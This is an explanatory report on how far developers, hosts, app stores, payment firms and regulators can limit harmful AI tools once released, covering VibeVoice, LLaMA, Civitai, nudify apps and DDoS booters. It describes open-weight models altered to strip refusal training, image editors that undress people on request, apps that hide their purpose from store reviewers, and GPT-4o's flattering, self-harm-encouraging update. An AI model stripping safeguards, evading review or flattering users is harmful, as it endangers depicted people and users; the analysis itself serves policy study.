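Hosted weights can also be stolen or leaked. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. If someone did steal the weights, closing the server would cut off every user except the thief and anyone the thief shared them with.

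### Open weights: the copies stay

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's control over GPT-4o, a hosted model, with its control over gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight one. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

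OpenAI has not tried to withdraw gpt-oss-120b. If it found a similar fault in the model, it could publish a better version and delete the old one from its own page. People who had the old version could keep using it and might never hear about the fault.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback" once weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the same point with the phrase "no undo button", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the irreversible spread of weights as a reason for countries to cooperate. These sources are not fully independent. For example, Bengio co-authored Casper's paper, and Casper helped write Bengio's report. But the claim needs little support from authority, because a downloaded copy of the weights runs without any contact with the developer.

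Release is irreversible for existing copies, but withdrawal can still affect people who don't have one yet. Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from the main hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though motivated people can still find a copy if somebody saved it or uploaded it elsewhere.

A developer that deletes a model soon enough after release may also do so before anyone who would share it has a copy. If one downloader in 1,000 would put the model back online, the chance of at least one such person is about 10% among 100 downloaders, 63% among 1,000 and over 99% among 5,000. At its current rate, gpt-oss-120b reaches 5,000 downloads in a little over an hour. That rate includes repeat and automated downloads, and the rate in the first hour after release may have been quite different. Still, a developer probably has hours to reconsider if its model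 is popular, and may have months if it is obscure.

Microsoft's 2024 release of the language model WizardLM 2 fits this estimate. Its researchers published the model and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

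### VibeVoice

Microsoft had more time to act, and a more serious reason to do so, with VibeVoice in 2025. VibeVoice turns a written script into speech. It could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, and could imitate a voice from a recording. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's public page, dates the release to 25 August.

To guard against deepfakes, Microsoft said each audio file was to include a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", and a hidden watermark, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio*. Microsoft's rules limited the model to research and prohibited impersonation, disinformation and changing a voice live during a call. None of these measures required users to contact a Microsoft server, so the company could not enforce them on users' computers.

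On 4 September, ten days after the release, Microsoft deleted the larger of its two VibeVoice models from Hugging Face and the whole project from GitHub. Somebody published a backup the same day. The maintainer of that backup says in PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025) that the code dates from about two days before the deletion and that the models are backed up too. People had probably saved copies for ordinary use, without expecting Microsoft to delete anything.

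The GitHub page returned on 5 September without the code. Microsoft said it had found "instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not say what people had done or how many cases there were. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the misuse was fraud, celebrity impersonation or something milder, or compare the number of cases with the number of downloads.

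The first version of the notice said that Microsoft had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could not literally meet that condition, because people with copies could keep misusing them. The company has since dropped the condition, and the notice now says only that it has removed the text-to-speech code. The first wording still appears beside news from December in ivanrdg's *VibeVoice*, a GitHub user's copy of the page, so the change came some months after the original notice.

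The withdrawal was also partial. The file list in Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* shows that the smaller model, with about 1.5 billion weights, was still on the company's Hugging Face page about a year after it was uploaded. GitCode's *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of the project's documentation, marks the larger model's download "Disabled" but still links to the smaller one. Microsoft has not explained the difference on its project page. It may have considered the smaller model less convincing and so less dangerous, or may have expected few people to use the weights without the code.

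In the table's terms, Microsoft removed the code and one of the model files. This took away the official source for new users but did not affect existing users. In April 2026, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News compared the withdrawn model with other speech tools and mentioned a community copy. The comment suggests that the model was still easy enough for an ordinary hobbyist to find and form an opinion on seven months later, though a single comment cannot show how many people still use it.

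### The narrower replacement

On 3 December 2025, Microsoft published a different speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, with about 0.5 billion weights. It speaks in one voice at a time, for around ten minutes. Microsoft supplies the voices, so a user cannot simply give it a recording of somebody else to imitate.

Microsoft's voice model VibeVoice needs each voice as a set of numbers, called an embedding. Microsoft removed the component that produces embeddings "to avoid users creating embedding on their own", according to *VibeVoice*, the model's description on Hugging Face, and asked anyone who wanted another voice to contact its team. Microsoft can't take the model back, but it can refuse to supply a voice, which gives it some of the control it would have over a hosted tool.

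An omission like this may only make voice cloning harder, not prevent it. In September, an anonymous commenter on Hacker News claimed that people can easily recreate missing voice components in other speech models. This is weak evidence about VibeVoice-Realtime, because the remark was general and made before the December model existed. However, rebuilding a component takes some skill, and many of the people who would try a ready-made voice cloner out of curiosity or spite would probably not get that far.

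The bigger weakness is that other people still distribute the August model. Anyone who wants to imitate a voice can use it, so the December model's safer design mainly benefits Microsoft's later releases. Microsoft would have protected more people by publishing the narrower model first.

### What a permissive licence leaves

A software licence is the copyright owner's permission to use and copy a program, usually with conditions. Another Hacker News commenter was surprised that Microsoft had deleted VibeVoice after releasing it under the MIT licence, a short, widely used licence. The licence did not prevent the deletion, and a developer may stop hosting its own files at any time.

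The licence limits what Microsoft can demand of others. It allows anyone to use, copy, change, publish and sell the software, provided they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with it. It has no end date and no clause for withdrawing permission. Lawyers have argued over whether an owner could revoke such a licence, but programmers generally treat it as permanent, and a court might be reluctant to punish people who relied on it. Whoever uploaded the VibeVoice backup therefore probably had Microsoft's express permission.

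Microsoft can publish later versions of VibeVoice on stricter terms and require copies to keep the licence notice. It can probably also object if somebody uses its name to make a modified copy look official. The licence does not let it forbid impersonation, but the law against fraud applies if someone uses VibeVoice to imitate a person's boss and request a bank transfer.

Microsoft's *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, the description of the December model, refers to the MIT licence but adds that the release is "not intended or licensed for" voice impersonation. That is hard to reconcile with the MIT licence, which doesn't limit what people use the software for. A user could argue that the licence had already given permission, while Microsoft could reply that the extra sentence was part of the terms. Until a court decides a case like this, it is safest to read the sentence as a request.

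Some developers restrict use through the licence from the start. *StyleStream 2.0* (2026) describes a system that changes the style of a voice, and its weights are to be released under a licence that prohibits impersonation and other malicious uses. The paper also lists the licence terms of the other speech software it used. Some of that software carries the MIT licence or the similarly permissive Apache 2.0, some excludes commercial use, and one set of classifiers excludes clinical, surveillance and privacy-invasive uses. Meta's Llama language models also come with restrictive conditions.

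A person who breaks a licence restriction may be infringing copyright or breaking a contract, which gives the developer grounds to sue or to complain to a host. The restriction does not stop the program from working, however. Companies with a known address and a reputation to protect are likely to comply. A fraudster who is already risking prison has little reason to worry about a licence, and the developer would have to identify them before suing.

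### Copyright notices and the LLaMA leak

A developer that has not given permission to share its model can send copyright notices to the sites that host copies. Under the main US procedure, the developer identifies the copy and claims that it infringes copyright. The host then removes the copy promptly to protect itself from liability. The uploader can object, and the host can restore the copy unless the developer goes to court.

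In 2023, Meta released LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, only to researchers who applied for access and accepted terms that excluded commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download the weights through a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices to hosting sites, including GitHub, and they removed some of the material. The notices could not remove the weights from the computers of people who had already downloaded them, or from the file-sharing network, where users pass pieces of a file directly to one another without a central host.

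Meta had a basis for complaining because its terms did not allow recipients to republish the weights. Microsoft would struggle to make the same complaint about a VibeVoice backup that kept the MIT notice. A restrictive licence therefore gives a developer a basis for complaint after a leak, even if it does not prevent one.

It isn't settled whether copyright covers weights. Copyright generally protects what a human author creates, and weights are numbers produced by an automated process. Developers can argue that people chose the data, the design and the training method. If courts reject that argument, takedown notices for weights will lose their legal basis, though notices for the accompanying code will not. Many hosts may comply anyway, because deleting a file is easier than a dispute with a large company.

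A takedown notice covers only the copies it identifies, so the developer has to find each new upload and send another notice. This is manageable with five copies on two sites, but much harder after hundreds of people have saved the file.

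## Does withdrawal reduce use when copies survive?

Some people think withdrawing a tool achieves nothing once anyone has saved a copy, because the people most likely to do harm with it will look hardest for it. Others reply that withdrawal still turns away most casual users, who give up when they find a dead link.

Both arguments can be right about the same tool, because the first is about people who already have a copy or are determined to get one, and the second is about people who would have come to it later.

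### Holders and newcomers

Withdrawing a downloadable tool can limit its spread even if everyone who has a copy keeps it. Suppose a tool has 95,464 users, the doubtful figure for DeepNude, when its developer withdraws it, and 100,000 more people would otherwise have started using it every month. If the developer keeps offering the tool, 1,295,464 people have it after a year. If the withdrawal deters half of the newcomers and the other half find a mirror, 695,464 people have it, about 46% fewer.

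The general formula is

reduction = (d × F × t) / (S + F × t)

where S is the number of people who hold a copy at the time of withdrawal, F is the number of newcomers a month, t is the number of months since, and d is the share of newcomers whom the withdrawal puts off. The reduction is about 26% after one month and creeps towards 50% as the years pass, because the original holders become a smaller part of the total.

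All the inputs except the first are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Newcomers a month without a withdrawal | Share put off | Users after a year, no withdrawal | Users after a year, withdrawal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | half | 1,295,464 | 695,464 | 46% |
| 100,000 | a tenth | 1,295,464 | 1,175,464 | 9% |
| 100,000 at first, halving every month | half | 295,415 | 195,440 | 34% |
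| 5,000 | half | 155,464 | 125,464 | 19% |

The third row is probably closest to DeepNude, whose audience came in a burst after a news story. The last row describes an older tool that most interested people already have, so withdrawing it reduces use much less.

The formula assumes that nobody stops using the tool. If a tenth of users stop each month, the reduction in the first row rises slightly, to 48%, because early holders stop and fewer people replace them.

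News of a withdrawal can also make people rush to get a copy while they still can. If 50,000 extra people do so in the first row's scenario, the withdrawal has not reduced the number of users by the end of the first month, although there are still 550,000 fewer by the end of the year. Friction doesn't deter everyone equally. If it deters half of all newcomers but only a fifth of those who intend to harm someone, the number of misusers after a year falls by about 19% instead of 46%. People it deters may still get a fake nude by asking someone who has the tool, as people do on the 4chan board.

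The important unknown is therefore d, the share of newcomers who give up when the official source disappears. Nobody seems to have measured d for a withdrawn AI tool, but there is evidence about how copies spread and which copies people use.

### Models with the safety training removed

Developers of open-weight language models usually train them to refuse harmful requests. Other people alter the weights to remove the refusals and publish the result. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks where these altered models go. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 keywords that included Chinese and Japanese terms, and also reviewed everything 15 prolific producers had published. An AI model then sorted the 17,727 results.

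It classed 3,471 of them as original altered models and 8,164 as repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on an ordinary computer. That is an average of about 2.4 copies per original, but one producer's 192 models account for roughly 1,800 of the copies, more than nine each. The other originals average about two.

The producers who alter models and the redistributors who repackage them are mostly different people. The researchers counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also repackaged models. Three redistributors made 52% of the copies. The busiest takes public requests and has had about 3,000 discussions with users about those requests.

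These findings support the view that withdrawal is ineffective. If a producer deletes a model, copies remain in several formats under accounts the producer doesn't control, sometimes on other sites. Some redistributors take requests, so the models people want most are the most likely to have copies. 10a Labs concludes that removing the original does not meaningfully reduce availability.

However, the study infers persistence from the number of copies and did not test it by following models after their producers deleted them. All 8,164 copies it counted were on Hugging Face, so many of them depend on one company's willingness to host them. After the researchers had collected their data, the account of one of the three large redistributors disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, which removed 936 of the copies, or 11%. The study says that these models persist elsewhere as further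 copies, but gives no count.

The study's evidence on use supports the friction argument. A search of GitHub also found 1,643 applications built on altered models. People published about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to speed up in mid-2025, when a registry that lets developers install a model with one command was maturing. The supply of altered models jumped only later, after a new tool made altering a model much easier in November 2025. Production then rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338.

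Application building took off months before November, so supply probably wasn't what had held developers back. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention the one-command registry, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The family of models that the registry offers by default runs 30% of the applications. Developers seem to have used the models that were easiest to install and ignored most of the others.

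This match in timing still doesn't prove a causal link, because AI coding assistants were also improving in 2025 and made it easier to write applications of every kind. The number of applications is also not a measure of the number of users. All 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), or about seven each, so many probably have hardly any users beyond their authors. The sorting is uncertain too, because the researchers relied on a single pass by an AI model and did not check its accuracy against human judgement.

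The study gives developers some reason to expect that withdrawing a model will reduce its use if the surviving copies are awkward to install. If a redistributor already offers the model through a one-command registry, withdrawal makes it almost no harder to install.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai, the model-sharing site where Hawkins and colleagues counted add-ons that reproduce real people's appearance, banned these add-ons in May 2025, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily". Civitai hosted the add-ons rather than developing them, but the effect on a newcomer was the same as if every developer had withdrawn at once.

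Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their files. Users had begun organising an archive earlier that month, when the site first signalled that its rules would change, and they worked faster after the announcement. They downloaded the add-ons and reuploaded them to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 had reappeared there.

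A notice period helps customers who depend on a tool for honest work, but it also gives everyone else time to save a copy. Skipping the notice period only partly solves this problem. Microsoft deleted VibeVoice without notice, and somebody published a backup the same day.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports 33,804 add-ons on Civitai that the site had tagged as depicting a real person, in data from 19 January 2025. The ratio of 5,000 to 33,804, about 15%, is not the share of the collection that survived.

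The 5,000 is a minimum. It covers only copies on one site that a reporter could match to a list of deleted add-ons, while hundreds of people were still uploading more, and it leaves out copies on private computers or in closed groups. The 33,804 total is also too low, because Civitai had four more months to collect add-ons before the ban. Researchers later counted at least 50,000 deleted add-ons of real people, which lowers the share to 10%. Measuring the survival rate properly would mean searching everywhere for a fixed list of deleted files, which nobody could do for private copies.

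Even an accurate survival rate would not show how much people still use the add-ons. If the archivists saved the popular ones first, 5,000 files could account for well over 15% of earlier downloads. But they may have copied whatever they could find, including hundreds of files that nobody wanted. Wagner and Cetinic also point out that the ban did not remove files already on people's machines.

Members of the archivists' group lost very little, but the ban did make the add-ons harder for newcomers to find. The copies on Hugging Face had generic names, so a newcomer who searched there for a celebrity would not find them. Before the ban, the same person could have browsed Civitai and seen the add-on with its name and sample pictures. After it, someone who had only heard that such add-ons existed probably found nothing.

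The effect of the ban on the number of fakes has not been measured. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) studies a part of Civitai where users pay others to make content, but its data stop in January 2025, and it leaves the effect of the May ban to future research. It does show that announcing a ban adds little friction if the site does not enforce it. Civitai had already banned paid requests for depictions of real people in August 2024, and such requests continued to appear afterwards.

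### Switching to another tool

In the earlier illustration, the withdrawal deterred 600,000 newcomers over a year. If 400,000 of them found another tool that did the same thing, the total number of people with such a tool would fall by only 200,000, or 15%. The withdrawn tool would have 46% fewer users, so the effect could look large to its developer even though it was small for the people in the photos.

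Replacing a withdrawn nudify tool has become much easier since 2019. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined the image-editing section of Hugging Face, where visitors can try models in a web browser through small applications called Spaces. On 25 June 2026 the researchers tested the models behind the Spaces that the site ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress the person, without trying to get around safeguards. Seven of the top nine models produced an undressed image.

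These are general image editors, not nudify tools, and users didn't have to install them. They take less effort to use than DeepNude did while it was on sale. If a developer withdrew a nudify tool today, its users could probably find a replacement in minutes.

The test consisted of one request to each of nine models, so it does not show what share of all image editors would comply. The nine were the site's top-ranked models, which may not be the ones people use most. But a person looking for a substitute needs only one that complies, and is likely to start at the top of the list.

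AI Forensics also monitored what visitors requested on popular Spaces and on some it set up itself. It found that 73% of requests were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. About six in ten of all requests were therefore attempts to do what DeepNude did. The figure describes only people who use free public demonstrations, but it shows that people also turn to general tools for this purpose when the tools allow it.

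Withdrawing any one of the seven developers' models would achieve little while the other six remained available. If all seven developers withdrew their models or added working safeguards, the effect could be large. The substitution argument therefore describes what one developer can achieve alone better than it justifies doing nothing, because it holds for each developer only while the others also do nothing.

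People also do not necessarily switch freely among models just because many exist. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds that a small number of models produce a disproportionate share of the sexual AI video online, and that variants of these models spread largely through a few platforms. These models may be the easiest to get or may give the best results. Either way, withdrawing one of them early would probably have had more effect than the number of other video models suggests.

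Substitution is also weaker when the withdrawn tool is much better than its rivals. Withdrawing the only model that can do something harmful gains time until someone else builds a comparable one, but withdrawing one of many similar models gains much less.

### Police seizures of DDoS-for-hire sites

The best measurements of what happens when a harmful consumer tool disappears come from outside AI, from websites called booters. Booters sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. They charge a few dollars a month and serve customers with little technical skill. The operators say they offer stress tests for networks, but customers mostly use the sites illegally, for example to knock opponents out of online games. Booters resemble nudify sites in their price, inexperienced customers and thin claim to a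 legitimate purpose.

In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied two waves of police action against booters. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose the targets. In the first wave, on 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. Twenty-five of the 48 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. Most of the new addresses closely resembled the old ones, and operators announced them to customers on Telegram.

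The returning booters had kept their software and could still reach many of their customers, yet their new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Operators of two of the 23 booters that never returned advertised their domains and source code for sale, much as DeepNude's maker did.

The number of attacks also fell, for six weeks at most. The researchers compared two sets of records from decoy machines that attackers mistake for useful equipment, one from a security company, and one from the booters' own published totals. They estimated the fall at 20–40%, although weekly counts in the individual datasets dropped by between about 18% and about 50%. Even if attacks had stayed 20–40% lower for all six weeks, the police would have prevented only as many as usually happen in one to two and a half weeks.

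The police probably did not cause all of that fall. Two of the four datasets also show a significant drop around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the measured effect as an upper limit.

The second wave of seizures, in May 2023, took 13 addresses belonging to 11 booters. Nine of these booters had also been targeted in the first wave. All 11 returned, and none of the four datasets shows a statistically significant fall in attacks. The operators who were easiest to discourage had presumably left after the first wave.

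*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found similar results earlier. It measured traffic at a large internet exchange and two internet providers before and after the FBI seized 15 booters in December 2018. Attack traffic fell only temporarily, and one booter was soon running again under a new address.

Attacks recovered even though the booters that police seized never regained their visitors, as would be expected if customers had switched to other services. Two large booters, which together reported more than half of all attacks, stayed about the same size through both waves, and new small services made up the rest. Police had redirected the seized addresses to a warning page, and the researchers used its logs to see where people went next. About a quarter of the visitors tried more than one seized booter, so many customers already knew of alternatives.

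Friction greatly reduced the use of particular booters, and copies had little to do with it. The harm came back because other people were selling the same service. A developer who looked only at use of its own tool would count the first wave as a success, even though victims suffered fewer attacks for only a few weeks.

A measure aimed at newcomers worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign while attacks on other countries kept rising, according to earlier research that Vu and colleagues summarise. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds. The effect disappeared soon after they ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

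The booter figures may not apply directly to AI tools. Booters are hosted, so their customers, unlike DeepNude's, had no copy to keep using. Withdrawing a downloadable tool could therefore reduce use less than seizing a booter. Police also arrested some operators, warned customers and set up fake booters, all of which may have frightened people away in a way that a developer's apology would not.

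Other differences point the opposite way. Booter operators wanted to stay in business and spent money on new addresses, whereas a developer who sincerely withdraws a tool does not try to win its users back. A six-week lull may also do more good against fake nudes than against DDoS attacks. Most booter attacks last only five to ten minutes, but a fake nude can circulate for years, so each one prevented spares someone lasting harm.

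The effect of a withdrawal is also harder to measure for AI tools. Attacks leave traces in network records, so researchers could tell that the fall lasted six weeks. Making a fake nude at home leaves no such trace. If a withdrawal reduced the number of fakes by 30% for six weeks, outsiders would probably not notice.

The researchers still think the seizures were worthwhile. In *Taking Down Booters*, a post on their group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, they argue that even short disruptions help when demand is high, such as during school holidays. They would consider it a success if booters went from casual tools for teenagers to niche services for committed criminals. Many customers were probably casual, since under 3% of the visits in the seized sites' logs came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address. If nudify tools have similar users, as Steel's survey of American teenagers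 suggests, making them harder to reach could prevent a good deal of harm even if it stopped no determined users.

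## Who else can stop a tool from spreading?

Police could disrupt the booters because every booter needed a web address that somebody else controlled. Released AI tools also depend on other businesses. A copy offered for download needs a host, and a nudify service often also needs an app store, a search engine, an advertising network or a card company to reach customers and collect payment. Each of these businesses can close one route to the tool, but none can delete a copy from a user's own machine.

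| Who | What they can cut off | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Code or model host | Copies on its own site, and the accounts that upload them | Mirrors elsewhere |
| Web host or other supplier | A site that relies on its service | The same site after it finds another supplier |
| App store | New installations and payments through the store | Websites, and programs from outside the store |
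| Search engine | Visitors who search for a tool | Visitors who know the address |
| Advertising network | Paid promotion to newcomers | Regular customers and word of mouth |
| Payment company | Card payments | Free tools, and payments in cryptocurrency |
| Court or regulator | Operators and intermediaries within its powers | Operators it cannot identify, or who live out of its reach |

### Code and model hosts

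GitHub removed copies of DeepNude in 2019 under its general rules. In April 2024 it proposed a rule specifically for deepfake tools and invited comments until 20 May. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* would forbid projects meant for making non-consensual intimate images or disinformation with AI, and projects that promote such uses or "suggest in any way" that people try them.

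Under this wording, a project's purpose and presentation matter more than its capabilities. A general face-swapping program could stay on the site even though somebody might make fake nudes with it. The same code would break the rule if its page advertised undressing people. The EU's ban is stricter here because it also depends on what a tool foreseeably does.

GitHub leaves dual-use code up because removing it also takes it away from people who learn from it or defend against it. It compared such code to malware, which it allows people to share for research because researchers build detectors by studying programs that exploit security flaws. The comparison works fairly well for deepfakes in general, since anyone building a detector needs fakes to test it on. It is a weaker defence of a nudify program, because a researcher could use a general tool to make test images of consenting people.

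How well a host's rule works depends on how the host enforces it. Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. But add-ons for depicting real people, which users had moved there from Civitai, were still up more than a week after 404 Media reported on them in July 2025, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. One add-on, for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, had been available for almost five months.

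Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the files it had found, and the company removed some of them. It did not ban the busiest uploaders, and a brief further search turned up many more such files in their accounts.

Transformer's June 2026 follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, describes one user with more than a dozen add-ons intended for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Most of the previous year's uploaders still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their files were gone.

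These were reporters' searches, not full counts, so they can't show whether Hugging Face held more of this material in 2026 than in 2025. They do suggest that the company mostly deleted what journalists pointed out. Closing a few accounts would probably have achieved more than deleting files, because a handful of users had uploaded much of the Civitai material, and an uploader who keeps an account can easily replace a deleted file.

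### The supplier that dropped MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes was a website for fake pornographic videos, with a forum where members sold custom videos and discussed how to make them. It had 12 million monthly users in November 2023. It closed on 4 May 2025, blaming an unnamed "critical service provider" that had stopped working with it.

The provider's decision seems to have had more effect than the site's own rules. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the site did little to enforce those rules, such as the one that limited targets to well-established celebrities.

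MrDeepFakes may not have closed only because it lost a supplier, though. Canadian and Danish journalists had been investigating the site with the research group Bellingcat, and on 7 May they named a Canadian pharmacist as a key figure behind it. If the owner expected to be exposed, that was another reason to close. Unlike many of the seized booters, the site did not come back, and it is hard to say whether that was because of the lost supplier or the journalists' investigation.

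Nobody seems to have traced where MrDeepFakes users went after the site closed. It had opened in 2018 after Reddit shut down a forum for similar videos, so this community had moved at least once before. The 4chan board that fills requests for fake nudes was busy in early 2026, but its image count doesn't show whether any of its members came from MrDeepFakes. Members who had learned to make deepfakes on the MrDeepFakes forum kept their software and skills.

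### Apps that changed after review

App stores have more control than most hosts. They check apps before listing them, can remove them later and often process the payments. In November 2026, WIRED reported that a network of apps had passed these checks by hiding what they did. Tamindir's *Apple ve Google'ı Kandıran Deepfake Uygulama Ağı Ortaya Çıktı* reports that AI Forensics, which did the research, linked 444 apps to the network and found more than 84,000 matching advertisements on Meta's platforms in 2026. In September, 27 of the apps were on Google Play and 21 were in Apple's App Store. Twenty of the Google Play apps were rated suitable for small children.

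When installed, these apps sent the developers' server details such as the user's language and where the user had come from. The server then determined whether the app showed a harmless service, such as pet portraits, or a page for making sexual images and videos of real people. Infobae's *Más de 400 apps que parecían inocentes ocultaban un generador de deepfakes* (2026) reports that arriving through an advertisement seems to have been one trigger for the hidden page, though the researchers could not establish all the conditions. A reviewer who opened the app directly from the store would probably have seen only the harmless service.

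Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED contacted it. The company said the apps had followed its rules at the time of review and that the developers later changed the website that supplied their content. Apple had added a rule on 16 October aimed at apps that conceal their purpose during review, and it can now also expel their developers. Google had removed most of the network's apps before WIRED got in touch.

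At the peak in spring 2026, the developers were registering about 30 sites and apps a week, so Apple's 19 removals amounted to less than a week of new registrations. But a new listing does not fully replace an old one, because it would have to attract users again. The most popular app had passed 100,000 downloads on Google Play before Google removed it.

The developers also helped investigators by mistakenly leaving a file on their websites that listed every address and app in the network, according to Clubic's *Des applications IA cachaient des outils de deepfakes sexuels sur l’App Store*. Once Meta had the list, it acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 of the apps from advertising. Investigators who find shared code like this can ask a platform to remove a whole network at once, which is much faster than reporting each app.

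There is some evidence that store action works against apps that are open about their purpose. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that nudify apps that were easy to find in March 2026 no longer came up in searches by June. In between, Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* had criticised the stores for directing people to such apps through their search functions, and Apple had removed 15 of them. However, the stores still carried 48 listings from the disguised network in September.

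Ordinary face-swapping apps are a harder problem, because removing those that can produce fake nudes would also affect many people who only want to put a friend's face on a film poster. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps, and 109 could produce fake nudes, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. Another 16 refused only some of the attempts. Presumably the remaining 30 refused them all, which suggests that a store could require safeguards without banning face-swapping.

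### Advertisements, searches and payments

Advertising matters most for newcomers, who may not know that a tool exists. Meta bans advertisements for nudify tools, but Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that at least 5,909 of the advertisements counted in 2026 promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta could have stopped more than half of the advertisements counted by checking new ones against a list it already had.

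Blocking one advertiser is less effective, because the operator can return under another name. In 2025 Meta barred the Hong Kong company behind the disguised apps, but its ads continued through other accounts. In June 2025 Meta sued a different Hong Kong company over a group of nudify apps. Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) then identified two more companies that appeared linked to the same apps.

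EU law requires platforms to disclose who pays for an advertisement, but *Meta's Unsuccessful Crackdown*, by the American Sunlight Project, found that Meta had accepted payer names such as "AB" and "111" for nudify advertisements in Europe. Meta showed accurate business details for the same apps in Singapore and Taiwan, so it seems to have had the information, or at least a way to collect it. Even an accurate payer name may not identify the developer. Greece Fact Check (2026) found that third-party companies had paid for several of the campaigns it examined.

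Search engines can make a tool harder to find without removing it. Google had moved deepfake pornography sites lower in its results by May 2024, and Google Play restricts searches for terms such as "nudify". Neither measure affects people who go straight to a site, who account for about half of visits to the busiest nudify sites.

Payment companies can hurt a service even if its customers are loyal. They helped push Civitai to ban add-ons depicting real people. In 2024, an online marketplace suspended sellers who were disguising payments for a nudify service, according to Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024). But some nudify sites also take cryptocurrency, and free models run at home involve no payments to block. Pressure on payments works best against hosted tools, which also have the highest running costs.

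### The EU ban

The European Union's ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers tools built for the purpose, general tools without reasonable safeguards, and organisations that use AI systems to make such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The provider of a general image editor can keep it on sale if it adds adequate safeguards.

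The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times (2026). The percentage applies when turnover exceeds €500 million. For small firms, the AI Act instead uses whichever limit is lower, so a nudify operator with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000. Desmarais says national authorities can also remove a system from the EU market, which may worry such an operator more than the fine.

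National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. People can complain to them or go directly to court. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

One question for the guidelines is how far the ban reaches into the supply chain of open models. The ban applies to AI systems, and an add-on that imitates a celebrity does nothing until someone combines it with an image model and a program, so an uploader could argue that the file is not a system. The ban probably does not cover a person with a saved copy at home, because the AI Act does not treat private users as deployers, though national criminal law may still apply.

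On the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked how they keep nudify apps from spreading through their services and what they do to stop users, including children, from downloading illegal ones. Noticias RCN's *Sistemas IA que generan o manipulan imágenes sexuales quedan prohibidos* notes that the requests could lead to investigations but do not mean that the companies have broken the law.

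The Commission had already asked Apple and Google about nudify apps in October 2025, according to Mediafax's *Verificarea vârstei, sub lupă. Comisia Europeană anchetează platformele online*. This request for information evidently did not stop the disguised network from starting to publish apps in both stores soon afterwards, although it may have encouraged some of the later removals.

### Operators abroad

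Critics of the ban doubt that EU authorities can do much about services outside the Union, and Entrevue (2026) raises the same problem. For example, the disguised network's developers appear to be Chinese, the company is registered in Hong Kong, and the network used only servers in China. An EU authority could fine the company but might never collect the money.

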